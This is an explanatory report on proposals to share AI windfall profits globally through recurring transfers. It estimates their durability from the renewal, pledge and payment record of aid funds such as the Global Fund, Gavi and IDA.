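# Sustaining AI windfall sharing as a recurring global transfer

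## What AI windfall sharing is and who proposes it

An AI windfall is profits or capital gains from advanced artificial intelligence far above what ordinary successful firms earn. AI windfall sharing is the idea that part of this wealth should go to people who own none of the companies that earn it. Most politicians who discuss sharing a windfall want to do so within their own country. A smaller group of researchers and campaigners wants to send part of it abroad every year or every few years, with no planned end. Such a recurring global transfer needs a payer (the government, firm or fund that gives the money) and a recipient (the country or person that gets it).

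### Why the money would start in a few countries

Only a few firms, based in a few countries, can build the most capable AI systems. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of work at the research organisation GovAI, place AI development in a few high-income countries and China. An official of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, said in October 2026 that value was moving into sectors such as semiconductors and AI, "where the barriers to entry are high and rising". UNCTAD blames these barriers on export controls, investment screening and conditions on supply chains, according to Global Issues' *Global trade reaches record $35 trillion despite conflicts* (2026).

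Trade figures fit that picture. Goods that enable AI have driven much of the recent growth in world trade, but a handful of economies took most of the export gains, according to the World Bank's *Global trade growth in 2026*. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned in October that the AI boom and high energy costs were widening economic divides, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). Exports are only a loose guide to ownership, since a pension fund in Toronto can hold shares in a Californian company. But a government with no AI firms at home has little AI profit to tax, and its citizens are less likely to own shares in those firms.

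*The Missing Institution*, an essay by Yelizarova for the Windfall Trust, an organisation that studies how to share AI wealth, starts from that gap in tax revenue. Yelizarova argues that the countries most exposed to AI often have the least money to soften its effects. For decades companies moved work to places with low wages. If machines undercut even the lowest wages, companies may bring production home, and poorer countries would lose the export jobs that drove their growth. National remedies such as tax reform or retraining cannot help much there, because the new profits fall under another country's tax laws. Yelizarova cites an estimate by the accounting firm PwC that AI could add $15.7 trillion to world output by 2030, of which $1.7 trillion, about 11%, would reach the Global South outside China. PwC made that estimate in 2017, so it is a better guide to the expected direction than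 to the amounts.

Clare and colleagues list three other reasons some people favour sharing: faster growth in poor countries, more national control over technology, and the strategic interests of the leading AI states, which might use benefits to win partners or to draw countries into common safety standards. Money serves the first aim best. Recipients can choose how to spend it, but it gives them no say over how anyone builds AI. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats redistribution as one pillar alongside technology transfer and controls on dangerous capabilities.

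One objection to windfall sharing is that a transfer is redundant if the market spreads AI's benefits by itself. Clare and colleagues point out that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of access to advanced models is falling fast. The objection is stronger against schemes that share software than against those that share cash, because a cheap model helps a garment worker in Dhaka who still has a job or a business to use it in, but does not replace a wage. The case for a yearly payment therefore depends heavily on how far AI pushes down labour income in places that receive little of the profit, which nobody yet knows.

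### The Windfall Trust's global dividend

Yelizarova proposes a global dividend of recurring payments to individuals from a fund that holds AI wealth. The fund would be modeled on sovereign wealth funds, the state-owned investment funds that several oil producers have built, but it would invest on behalf of humanity instead of one state. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, describes a version in which everyone born on Earth would have a right to a share of the capital.

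Payments would begin with the poorest communities. As the fund grew, it would raise the amount and reach more people. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, the summary of a talk by Yelizarova, calls this a steadily rising income floor. Starting with the poorest has a practical purpose as well as a moral one, because a young fund could do some good before it could cover everyone, and could build the payment systems and public trust that a larger scheme would need. In the long run, everyone would be able to meet basic needs even if work no longer provided the means.

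Two existing schemes serve as models for the global dividend. Alaska pays every resident a yearly dividend, typically between $1,000 and $2,000, from a fund built on oil revenue. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and holds children's shares in trust until adulthood. Yelizarova notes that Alaskans do not own their fund and the state can reduce or pause the dividend in a budget crisis, whereas tribal law protects the Cherokee payments as an entitlement. The global dividend would aim to be closer to the Cherokee model, giving everyone a formal, durable claim simply because they are a person. No court or treaty now recognises such a claim, and Yelizarova considers drafting one a central problem.

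In the precedents, recipients can vote against the politicians who cut their payments, as Alaskans can when legislators reduce the dividend. A global fund would lack this feature because a recipient in Malawi, for example, has no vote in Washington or Beijing.

Yelizarova presents the payment as a right rather than charity. Modern AI systems depend on shared infrastructure, public data and accumulated human knowledge. Everyone has inherited that knowledge, so everyone has a legitimate claim to part of the value that companies make from it. Yelizarova adds a bargain in which the rest of society could grant AI companies the broad copyright exemptions they want in exchange for a living income. The argument supports sharing some of the value better than it establishes how much. Companies also contribute capital, chips and skilled work, and earlier inventions drew on common knowledge without leading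 to a global dividend.

The reason people give for sharing AI's benefits affects how long they will expect the sharing to continue. Compensation for lost jobs can stop when the harm stops, but an inheritance of shared human knowledge has no such end point. The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI, drew this distinction after asking 1,041 people in 64 countries why the benefits should be shared. In the survey, *Built on Shared Knowledge*, run with the Windfall Trust, 46% chose the answer that AI builds on shared human knowledge, 32% chose compensation for lost jobs, and 13% chose payment for the use of personal data.

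On the design of a fund, the same respondents mostly agreed with Yelizarova. Asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose cash sent directly to people and 9% chose government grants or better public services. Some 64% would start where people are poorest, even if AI did not cause the poverty. Their top worry was corruption, which 48.7% named. For their own community after widespread automation, however, 57% preferred free public services and 10% preferred cash. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want the services but do not trust their governments to run them. It recruited respondents online, two-thirds of them under 35, and does not present the results as representative of any country. The answers also do not show how long taxpayers in a rich country would keep funding people in other countries.

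Yelizarova acknowledges that the idea has limits. It addresses one scenario, in which AI takes over a growing share of valuable work and the gains go to a handful of companies and countries. Yelizarova does not present this scenario as a forecast. A world in which many countries had advanced AI would need different institutions. The dividend could not supply the identity or purpose that people get from work. Governments struggle to tax powerful industries at home, and getting multinational companies to commit to worldwide contributions would be harder. Public understanding also matters. When Russia gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies after the Soviet collapse, many people who needed cash sold them cheaply to brokers, and the wealth ended up with a few oligarchs.

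Yelizarova expects that a crisis might overcome the political resistance, as depression and war did before 44 nations met at Bretton Woods in 1944 and founded the IMF and the World Bank. This is a reasonable account of how such a fund might begin, but it explains less about how payments would continue in the twentieth year, long after the crisis has passed.

### Other proposals, by source of money

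Some proposals rely on profit pledges by firms. *The Windfall Clause*, a GovAI report with global aims, would have AI firms commit in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits. A newer scheme, *The intelligence dividend*, would take a rising share of a firm's total profits above 0.25% of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It would pay everyone an equal dividend, though it estimates that nobody would receive a payment in the first decade.

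Taxes are the most familiar source, and so far the one most confined to individual countries. Kim Yong-beom, a former policy chief to South Korea's president, suggested in May 2026 that the country pay its citizens an "AI dividend" from the AI boom's extra tax revenue, according to 凤凰网's *AI夺走工作前，七套分蛋糕方案已开跑* (2026), a Chinese overview of seven sharing schemes. Yelizarova proposes that governments pass some of the revenue from such taxes to an international fund, but Francesco Fuso Nerini of Oxford's Environmental Change Institute cautions that national boundaries often limit windfall taxes and social wealth funds.

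A public fund could instead own shares in AI companies and pay out part of their value. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed one for Americans, and Byrne (2026) proposes a National AI Dividend Fund for Britain in *A Piece of the Machine*. Clare and colleagues mention a global version, an "AI Growth Bond" that would acquire shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally.

AI founders and foundations can give abroad whenever they wish. The AI boom could bring $50 billion to $100 billion a year in philanthropic spending over the next few years, according to *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026). In this series, the Center for Global Development, a think tank, suggests uses for the money in global health and education. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. More than 1,000 people have signed *The AI Pledge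 for Humanity*, which asks those who gain from AI to help fund an unconditional income floor.

### Who pays anything today

No global scheme of this kind appears to have paid anyone by early December 2026, and a fund with assets and recipients remains a proposal. The Windfall Trust does policy work. Its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* sets out tools for governments facing economic disruption, and OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* lists a network of national working groups and one international group that the Trust will run.

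Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has come closest to putting up capital. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it committed 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations", which could in principle include poor people abroad, though nothing requires the fund to include them. The fund is a wholly owned Anthropic company, and on 26 October EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that its recipients and governance were still undecided. Elon Musk responded by promising one SpaceX share to every child in America next year, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*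 (2026).

Existing cash programmes each serve people within one country. The overview by 凤凰网 reports more than 200 basic-income pilots in the United States and describes a programme there that pays about $1,000 a month for a year to workers who lost jobs to AI. It also notes that the Marshall Islands introduced a nationwide basic income in 2025. According to the overview, interest has moved from taxing profits to holding shares because the leading AI companies earn little profit or lose money, even as their owners' paper wealth grows.

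### How large a transfer could be

The usual threshold for an AI windfall is 1% of gross world product, a figure given as an example in the debate over the Windfall Clause. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026) reports that the IMF's October 2026 forecast puts world output for the year at just over $128 trillion, up from $126.3 trillion in the April edition of the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026). One per cent is therefore about $1.28 trillion.

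The natural comparison is official development assistance (ODA), which is government aid to poorer countries as counted by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states. Preliminary figures from the OECD (2026) put ODA at $174.3 billion in 2025, or 0.26% of the donors' gross national income (GNI), the total yearly income of their residents. At the high end, Bothe, Chancel and colleagues (2026), in *The Global Justice Platform*, model a Global Justice Fund for climate, infrastructure, health and education. *The Global Justice Report*, by the Global Justice Project, puts the fund's spending at an average of 10.3% of world output a year until 2060.

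| Yearly sum | US dollars | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| AI philanthropy, as CGD estimates it | $50–100 billion | 0.04–0.08% |
| ODA in 2025 | $174.3 billion | 0.15% |
| Profit at which *The intelligence dividend* starts | $320 billion | 0.25% |
| Common windfall threshold | $1.28 trillion | 1% |
| Global Justice Fund, at 2026 output | $13.2 trillion | 10.3% |

One per cent of world output, about $1.28 trillion, is more than seven times the total aid that OECD donors gave in 2025. But the 1% is a level of profit, and only part of that profit would go abroad. A firm that earned this much would have to give away about 14% of it to match the 2025 aid. No firm is close to earning that much. The most profitable company in the world was several hundred billion dollars short when the Future of Life Institute made the comparison.

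The Windfall Trust would start with the poorest because payments to everyone would be small. Even the full $1.28 trillion, divided among some 8.3 billion people, comes to roughly $155 each a year, far below an Alaskan dividend. If only the poorest billion received it, each would get $1,280 a year, which can exceed a year's income in a very poor country.

Besides giving a sense of scale, ODA is the longest record of rich countries paying poor ones year after year. Governments usually set aid budgets every year. International aid funds, such as the World Bank's arm for the poorest countries, also depend on replenishments, which are fundraising rounds, usually held every three to five years, in which donors pledge money. Pledge conversion is the share of pledged money that arrives as cash. Every budget vote, pledging round and late payment is an occasion for a renewal decision, meaning any decision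 by a payer that can continue, cut or end the transfer. In 2025 such decisions helped to shrink ODA by 23.1% after inflation, the largest yearly fall on record.

An AI windfall would change the amounts, but those decisions would remain. A later board can reinterpret a profit pledge, a new legislature can repeal a tax or divert money from a fund, and a founder can lose interest. The people who would rely on the money for food and school fees have no say in these choices. The question is which designs survive when payers must decide repeatedly whether to continue.

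## Count the renewals and estimate the odds of each

Anyone judging an AI windfall transfer can start by listing every renewal decision between the promise and the payment, then checking how often similar decisions have gone wrong.

Some international aid funds have faced such decisions for decades. Their money passes through five steps:

1. Pledge: a payer promises a sum for the coming round, often with conditions.
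2. Budget vote: a legislature approves the money, usually one year at a time.
3. Signed agreement: the payer and the fund settle amounts and dates in writing.
4. Cash transfer: officials release each instalment.
5. Next round: payers decide whether to pledge again, and how much.

A three-year pledge with yearly votes and yearly instalments needs at least eight decisions: one pledge, one agreement, three votes and three transfers. Over thirty years, that makes at least eighty for each payer. Most are routine, but the list should record who can stop the money at each step and what happens if nobody acts. Inaction stops the payment in an ordinary aid budget but lets it continue under a standing law or a trust.

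### One US pledge, step by step

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria pays for treatment and prevention in more than 100 countries and asks donors for money every three years. The United States is its largest donor and has supplied about a third of its funding. The Biden administration pledged up to $6 billion for the fund's seventh replenishment, covering 2023 to 2025.

The US pledge was "up to" the headline amount because it offered one dollar for every two from other donors. Those donors pledged just over $9.8 billion, so the US commitment came to about $4.9 billion, according to Friends of the Global Fight (2026), an American group that lobbies for the fund. The matching condition had reduced the headline pledge by some $1.1 billion before any American official decided to cut anything.

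Congress then approved the money, but the US had paid only $3.12 billion by late 2025, according to Think Global Health's *The United States Maintains Its Global Fund Commitment*. That was 64% of the matched commitment and 52% of the headline figure. The director of the advocacy group RESULTS complained in its *U.S. recommits to 1:2 match for Global Fund* that the missing funds were "already pledged, already matched, and already appropriated".

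Congress tried again in its 2026 spending bill, noting that enough unspent money remained to meet the old pledge. In July 2026 the State Department released $661 million after months of delay. Maui Now's *Schatz* (2026) reports that Senator Brian Schatz, the senior Democrat on the Senate subcommittee for foreign aid spending, said the administration was still withholding close to $2 billion. Schatz's figures may mix seventh-round money with later budgets, so adding the $661 million to the earlier $3.12 billion may not give the right total. KFF's *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review* (2025), a fact sheet the health policy group keeps up to date, reports that the pledge was still not fully paid on 6 August.

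Accounts differ on who held the money back. Schatz accused the State Department, while Partners In Health's *Congress Funded Global Health* points to the White House budget office. A list of renewal decisions that stopped at the budget vote would omit both.

The next pledge has begun the same way. In November 2025 the Trump administration promised $4.6 billion for 2026 to 2028. Congress voted $1.25 billion as the first instalment, $400 million less than the year before, as KFF's *Global Health Funding in the FY 2026 National Security, Department of State* reports. To meet the pledge, Congress must now average about $1.68 billion in the two remaining years, up from the $1.53 billion a year that three equal instalments would have required.

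The matching condition could also reduce this pledge. US law used to cap the American share of the fund's money at a third. That cap lapsed in March 2025, but Congress can restore it in any spending bill, and RESULTS describes the new pledge as another match of one US dollar for every two from other donors. Other donors have pledged about $8.05 billion, so the US would contribute only about $4 billion under that match.

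The House bill for fiscal year 2027 would give officials less time to spend the money Congress approves. Money for the Global Fund has usually stayed available for five years. The bill would make it available for three, and money for the vaccine fund Gavi for one, according to KFF's *House Appropriations Committee Releases FY 2027 National Security, Department of State*. An official who wanted to stop a payment could then wait for the money to expire. The Senate committee released its own bills in November, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026).

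### The arithmetic of many rounds

If a transfer has the same chance *p* of surviving each round, and the rounds are independent, its chance of surviving *n* rounds is *pⁿ*. With a 90% chance of surviving each round, it has about a 35% chance of surviving ten.

| Chance of surviving each round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
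| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

A designer who wants a 90% chance of lasting ten rounds therefore needs about 99% in each. Few political decisions are that reliable.

Cuts compound in the same way. If each round is 14% smaller than the one before, five cuts leave 0.86⁵, or 47%, of the original sum. Recipients would then have lost more than half their money even if every payer had kept paying. Inflation would reduce the value further if the payments did not rise with prices.

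Longer funding rounds mean fewer renewals. Thirty years contain ten three-year rounds but only six five-year rounds, so if each renewal has a 90% chance of success, the chance that the transfer survives them all rises from 35% to 53%. Longer rounds help only if the risk comes from the renewal itself. If it instead builds up over time, for instance because a hostile government occasionally takes office, a five-year round is riskier than a three-year one. Gavi, for example, raises money for five years at a time, and the US withdrew its last pledge a year after making it.

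### Why the rounds are not independent

The formula treats the rounds as independent, but a fund's level of donor support tends to persist from one round to the next. Some funds have strong support and others have weak support, and an outsider may not know which is which. Suppose half of all funds have a 99% chance of renewal in each round and half have an 81% chance. The average is still 90%, but about 90% of the strong funds and 12% of the weak ones survive ten rounds, so 51% of all funds survive instead of the 35% the formula gives. A fund that has already lasted ten rounds is much more likely to be one of the strong ones.

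Persistence also makes missed payments come in runs, because a government that refuses to pay this year will probably still be in office next year. A cut lowers the starting point for the next negotiation, since donors compare their new pledge with their last one. A minister who restores only half of a cut can therefore announce an increase.

Several payers can also cut their contributions in the same year, because of a recession or because cutting aid has become popular. A matching rule links their payments even when their politics differ. Under the US match of one dollar for every two from other donors, each $1 billion that others withdraw can remove another $500 million of US money. Matching is meant to draw in contributions, and it does when other donors are giving more, but it deepens the shortfall when they give less.

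For these reasons, 35% and 47% are better read as stress tests than as forecasts. A designer can vary the assumptions to see which ones matter. For example, assuming a 14% cut in every round is harsher than anything in the Global Fund's history, since its country grants grew slightly between 2020 and 2023.

### The Global Fund

By the end of March 2026, the Global Fund's eighth replenishment had raised $12.65 billion against a target of $18 billion. Its *Update on Resource Mobilization and the Eighth Replenishment* (2026) reports a 14% fall from the previous round, measured against internally adjusted figures. The fall is about 20% if the earlier US pledge is counted at its full $6 billion. Five successive falls of 20% would leave 33% of the original sum, compared with 47% after five falls of 14%.

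Donors have also paid a smaller share of their pledges than in earlier rounds. By the same date they had paid $11.9 billion, or 86%, of their adjusted pledges to the seventh round, compared with 92% for the sixth and 95% for the fifth at the same stage. Some of the missing money may still come, so the shortfall may reflect delay as well as default. The fund had already lowered the pledges in its accounts, so the 86% overstates how much of the original pledges donors have paid. The cash received was about 75% of the roughly $15.8 billion in headline pledges.

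About $1.9 billion was still missing. Late in 2025 the US alone owed about $1.8 billion of its matched commitment, so one payer may account for most of the gap, although the Global Fund mentions several donors who had not paid in full. An average conversion rate can hide this dependence on one payer, because a transfer with fifty reliable payers and one large unreliable one will have a respectable average until the large one stops paying.

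A signed agreement seems to be the useful early sign that money will arrive. Donors had signed agreements worth $12.24 billion for the seventh round, and the cash received equalled 97% of that sum. For the eighth round, only 37% of donors had signed by March 2026, for a total of $2.8 billion. How firmly a signature can bind a government is a legal question, but in this record, most of the money that failed to arrive had not been covered by a signed agreement.

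The Global Fund now grades pledges by how likely they are to arrive. Its *2026–2028 Allocation Period* (2026) distinguishes between pledges that donors have announced and documented, stated intentions, and pledges that staff expect. To count an expected pledge, staff must be 90% confident of it, at least 90% of it must be free of restrictions, and the donor should announce it within 90 days. Each country's allocation letter also allows the fund to take money back if pledges fail.

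Even a good pledge does not reach recipients in full. The fund started with $12.643 billion in pledges. It subtracted $588 million for risk, exchange rates, technical assistance and similar items, $930 million for running costs, and $544 million that donors had reserved for particular uses. It added $200 million left over from the previous period. It then set aside $260 million for special investments and added $263 million that it expected countries to leave unspent. That left $10.783 billion for country grants, about 85 cents for each dollar pledged.

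The Global Fund has already cut grants after awarding them. In 2025 it cut $1.43 billion from current grants, about 11% of the total and as much as 16% in some places, according to Devex's *Global Fund plans to cut $1.4 billion from grants*. In board slides, the Global Fund attributed the cut to unfulfilled or uncertain pledges. South Africa's allocation fell from 8.5 billion rand to about 7.1 billion, according to allAfrica's *Global Fund to Cut R1.4-Billion to SA for HIV, TB and Malaria*. The formula for the cuts started from money that countries were not expected to have spent, according to the Global Fund's inspector general. This avoids asking anyone to return cash, but it can hurt programmes that planned to do most of their work late in the cycle.

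Over three cycles, the Global Fund's country grants rose from $12.7 billion to $13.1 billion, then fell to $10.78 billion, according to *Global Fund fundraising shortfall hits country allocations* (Ravelo, 2026). The latest figure is about 18% below the amount first promised for the previous cycle. The fund reports a drop of 9.3% because it compares the latest figure with what remained after that promised amount was cut.

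Some recipients will drop out altogether. *Global Fund Appoints Mark Dybul As Executive Director* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that 35 countries are due to lose grants for at least one disease and pay for those programmes themselves. The fund's odds of survival are therefore a poor guide to whether any one country will keep receiving money. The fund could last another fifty years, but a family in a country that leaves would no longer receive the transfer.

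Budget timing also caused problems. The European Commission missed the November 2025 pledging summit because the new round straddled two of the EU's long-term budgets, and it said it could not legally promise money from a budget that did not yet exist. It later pledged €700 million. Health Policy Watch's *Global Fund Faces $5bn Shortfall as France Slashes Support, EU Delays Pledge* calculates that this pledge, spread over four years instead of three, was about 26.5% less per year. A transfer with a few large payers could avoid some of these problems by matching its rounds to their budget periods, which is easier with two payers than with sixty.

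The fund also tried collecting pledges over several months instead of at a single summit. This let donors commit when their domestic politics allowed and reduced the damage one bad week could do. But the fund's staff concluded that the method needs a firm closing date, since donors otherwise put off deciding.

### Gavi and the African Development Fund

Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, helps poor countries buy vaccines. At its June 2025 summit, it secured more than $9 billion against a target of $11.9 billion, according to Ashmore and Agustí Strid (2026) in *Multilateral replenishments in a turbulent climate*. The Center for Global Development's *The Concessional Funds Need a Major Overhaul* gives the target as $9 billion, which Gavi would have met rather than fallen about a quarter short.

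More worryingly, Gavi lost a pledge it already had. In June 2024 the Biden administration promised $1.58 billion, and a year later the Trump administration declined to honour it. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., accused Gavi of ignoring vaccine safety without giving evidence. Congress kept voting money for Gavi, but the administration did not pass it on.

In July 2026 the State Department said it would release $600 million immediately, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *Trump administration unfreezes $600 million for Gavi for global vaccine effort*. Gavi confirmed that the money covered the 2025 and 2026 budgets. The sum equals 38% of the abandoned pledge. Gavi had first agreed to work towards replacing vaccines that contain a mercury-based preservative, and the State Department made any later support depend on performance and reform.

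A simple count of failures would describe this case poorly, because the payer stopped for about a year and then resumed with a smaller sum and a new condition. A vaccine programme with some savings can survive a year's gap, but a family that buys food with the transfer may not be able to wait.

The African Development Fund, which makes grants and cheap loans to Africa's poorest countries, raised a record $11 billion in December 2025, more than most people expected. In June the Center for Global Development had doubted that the fund could match the $8.9 billion from its previous round. The US had decided not to pay the last instalment of its earlier pledge, and France, Germany and the UK were also pulling back. Those four countries had supplied 45% of pledges.

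Two new payers lifted the total above the earlier round's. The OPEC Fund, a development lender owned by oil-exporting states, contributed $2 billion, and the Arab Bank for Economic Development in Africa contributed $800 million. Without them the total would have been $8.2 billion. Twenty-three African countries also gave $182.7 million, which was under 2% of the total but five times as much as before, and 19 of them were contributing for the first time. So a fund can survive when its main payers pull back if others have a reason to join, and forecasters can also be too pessimistic. The US returned to Gavi but is not known to have returned to this fund. As the Center for Global Development described the fund's accounts, they still record the unpaid last US instalment as a loss.

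The $11 billion was also less than half of the $25 billion the fund had wanted. But targets are a poor measure of survival, because a fund's managers choose them and may aim high to encourage donors. The size of the previous round is a better baseline for estimating whether recipients will get as much as before.

### IDA

The International Development Association (IDA), the World Bank's arm for the poorest countries, has the longest track record. It has completed 21 funding rounds since 1960. In December 2024 it announced a record $100 billion, up from $93 billion in the previous round.

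Donors supplied only $23.7 billion of that, short of the $27 billion to $28 billion IDA had been aiming for. Chadwick (2024), in *Was the World Bank’s IDA replenishment a win?*, reports that this was almost the same as the $23.5 billion in the previous round, and that donor contributions have fallen by 20% in a decade after inflation. At that rate, they would halve in real terms in about 31 years even if no round failed.

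Exchange rates explain part of the weak result. Japan pledged 13% more yen than last time, but the pledge was worth almost 20% less in dollars. At 2021 exchange rates, the total would have been at least $25.9 billion, according to the Center for Global Development's *IDA Prevails, Others Flail* (2024). A recipient who spends dollars still receives less. Six months after the announcement, the Trump administration cut the US pledge from $4 billion to $3.2 billion, and France cut its pledge by 20%.

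IDA could still grow because more than three quarters of its money comes from sources other than donors. Past borrowers repay their loans, more profitable parts of the World Bank hand over some of their income, and IDA borrows on financial markets. Over the past decade it almost doubled in size with no matching rise in donor money. A bad pledging round therefore hurts IDA less than it would hurt the Global Fund, which passes on grants as donors pay for them.

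The protection comes from lending, which limits how far an AI dividend could copy it. About a quarter of IDA's spending now goes out as grants, up from 10% a decade ago, because more of the countries it supports are deep in debt. Grants bring no repayments, so IDA proposed cutting them by 10% unless countries at high risk of debt distress took very cheap loans instead. A scheme that gives cash to poor families would have no repayments, so it would need some other income that doesn't require a fresh vote.

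### Competition between funds

A pledging round can go badly because other funds are raising money around the same time. Over 2024 and 2025, almost all the large aid funds asked donors for money, seeking a record $100 billion in total. Center for Global Development's *The 2024–2025 Replenishment Traffic Jam* (2024) tracks 13 of these funds and finds that the same few donors finance nearly all of them. For the largest funds, ten governments supply between 60% and 97% of the money. A finance minister who has just pledged generously to one fund can easily cite that pledge when turning down the next.

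Donors have shifted their pledges as the number of funds has grown. Twenty years ago, development banks' funds for poor countries received over 75% of pledges, and they now receive less than half. Health funds nearly doubled their share and climate funds more than tripled theirs. This shift in priorities may explain part of IDA's stagnation, in which case a smaller pledge to one fund does not always mean that donors are giving less overall.

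New fundraising efforts have had the most difficulty. By December 2024, the Pandemic Fund, launched in 2022, had raised $982 million of its $2 billion goal, and the World Health Organization's first fundraising round had raised $3.8 billion of its $7.1 billion goal. Of that $3.8 billion, $2.1 billion came through agreements with partners such as Gavi and the Global Fund, which raise their own money from many of the same governments.

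An AI fund that relied on aid budgets would have to wait behind existing funds. In February 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for voluntary contributions to a Global Fund on AI, which would build skills, data and computing capacity in developing countries. Its $3 billion target is less than a quarter of what the Global Fund for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria raised in a poor round. The Center for Global Development has urged donors to stop creating new funds and support the effective ones they have. A windfall scheme with its own revenue could avoid this competition, though a government short of money might try to take that revenue.

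### The funds that did not survive

IDA has had 21 numbered replenishments, the African Development Fund 17 and the Global Fund 8, for a total of 46. All three funds still exist, but they are in the sample because they survived, so their record does not show that such funds almost never fail.

If a hundred funds each had a 10% risk of collapse in every round, about eleven would remain after 21 rounds by luck. A researcher who studied only those eleven would find 231 successful rounds and no failures, and might conclude that the risk was near zero. IDA's record alone cannot rule out a 10% risk per round, because a fund with that risk has an 11% chance of matching it. The Global Fund's eight rounds are even weaker evidence.

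The Global Fund has also come closer to failure than its unbroken series of replenishments suggests. By 2011, donor shortfalls, investigations into misused grants and worries about oversight had contributed to the cancellation of a new round of grants (Ratevosian 2026, *Ten Questions Shaping the Global Fund's Future*). The fund spent the next two years rebuilding itself. A count of replenishments would miss the cancellation because the cancelled round was for payments to countries, not pledges from donors.

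Studies of international organisations give a wider sample that includes organisations that no longer exist. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *Death of International Organizations* (2020) followed intergovernmental bodies from 1815 to 2015 and found that more than a third had ceased to exist. Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) found that about half of the international economic organisations it studied still did their work and roughly a tenth were dead. Nearly four in ten were what Gray calls zombies, which kept some staff or held meetings but made little progress on their aims.

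These samples have the opposite weakness, because they include trade clubs and regional bodies that never paid anyone, and some organisations that closed because they had finished their job or merged with another. Their death rates are therefore a poor direct estimate for a large fund with many recipients. But Gray's zombies are a reason not to count a transfer as alive just because its office is still open. The measure that matters to recipients is whether the payment arrives and how large it is.

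| Decision | What the record gives |
|---|---|
| Payers hold another round | 46 of 46 at three surviving funds |
| New round against the last one | African Development Fund up 24%; IDA donor money down about 6.5% per round after inflation; Global Fund down 14–20% |
| Payers convert pledges to cash | Global Fund: 86–95% of adjusted pledges at the same stage; about 75% of headline pledges in the seventh round |
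| Payers honour signed agreements | Cash equal to 97% of signed sums at the Global Fund |
| Largest payer keeps its word | US paid 52% of its headline Global Fund pledge by late 2025, and cut its IDA pledge by 20% |
| Fund pays what it awarded | About 89% at the Global Fund after the 2025 cut; 84% in South Africa |

Multiplying all these rates together would count the same loss twice. The Global Fund cut its grants in 2025 because pledges had failed, so the 86% and the 89% largely measure the same loss.

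A rough estimate can still combine the odds of survival with the size of the payments. A common rule of thumb adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which turns 46 out of 46 into 47 out of 48, or 98%. Subtracting one percentage point for failed funds missing from the record gives 97% per round, and a 74% chance of lasting ten rounds. That deduction is a guess, and a larger one would be easy to defend. If donor money also shrank at IDA's pace, a surviving fund would have about 51% of its original real value after thirty years. Multiplying the two gives an expected payment of about 38% of the first one in real terms. In this estimate, the gradual shrinkage lowers the expected payment more than the risk of collapse does.

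## Tell donor fatigue from a political or budget shock

Aid fell by almost a quarter in 2025, and the right way to protect a future transfer depends on why it fell. Donor fatigue is a decline in giving caused by repeated requests or a long commitment. If payers are tired of being asked, a fund should ask less often or find money that needs no request. A political or budget shock is a sudden event, such as an election, a war or a banking crisis, that leads a payer to cut or stop funding. Asking less often won't prevent such a cut, but a fund can prepare for one by having more payers and saving money in good years to keep payments level in bad ones.

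A reserve can be the wrong remedy when income keeps falling. Suppose a fund holds a reserve worth one year of payments. It could fill a 23% gap for four years, by which time a hostile government may have left office. If the fund's income instead shrinks by 5% every year, the same reserve runs out in the seventh year, with income still falling.

### What each explanation predicts

Donor fatigue should cause a slow decline in giving across most donors that deepens as requests repeat. If the cause is a political or budget shock, giving should drop suddenly among a few donors, soon after an identifiable event with a known date.

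Giving in the years after the drop is harder to interpret because aid budgets change slowly. *Determinants of Donor Generosity* (Fuchs, Dreher and Nunnenkamp, 2012) tested 16 explanations for the size of aid budgets on 22 donor countries from 1976 to 2008. The previous year's aid was among the most reliable predictors. When income per head rose by 10%, aid rose by about 0.016% of GNI in the short run and about 0.065% in the long run. The long-run effect is about four times the short-run effect, which implies that about three quarters of any change carries over into the next year. After a one-off cut, 42% of the gap would remain three years later and 24% five years later, so low giving long after a shock is not evidence of fatigue.

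Cuts across many donors or several years don't prove fatigue either. A war can push many governments to rearm and cut aid at the same time, and a government can phase in a single cut over several budgets, which makes a sudden decision look like a gradual decline.

### The fall of 2025

The OECD publishes two measures of ODA. Its headline measure, the grant equivalent, counts only the part of a loan that amounts to a gift. The net measure is the cash donors pay out minus the loan principal recipients repay. The two can differ substantially for countries that lend a lot. Japan's 2025 aid, for example, is about 20% higher on the headline measure. The two totals are close for all donors combined.

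| | Grant equivalent | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Change in 2024 | −6.1% | −8.5% |
| Change in 2025 | −23.1% | −23.3% |
| Five largest donors' share of the 2025 fall | 95.7% | 93% |
| US share of the 2025 fall | 75.1% | 70% |

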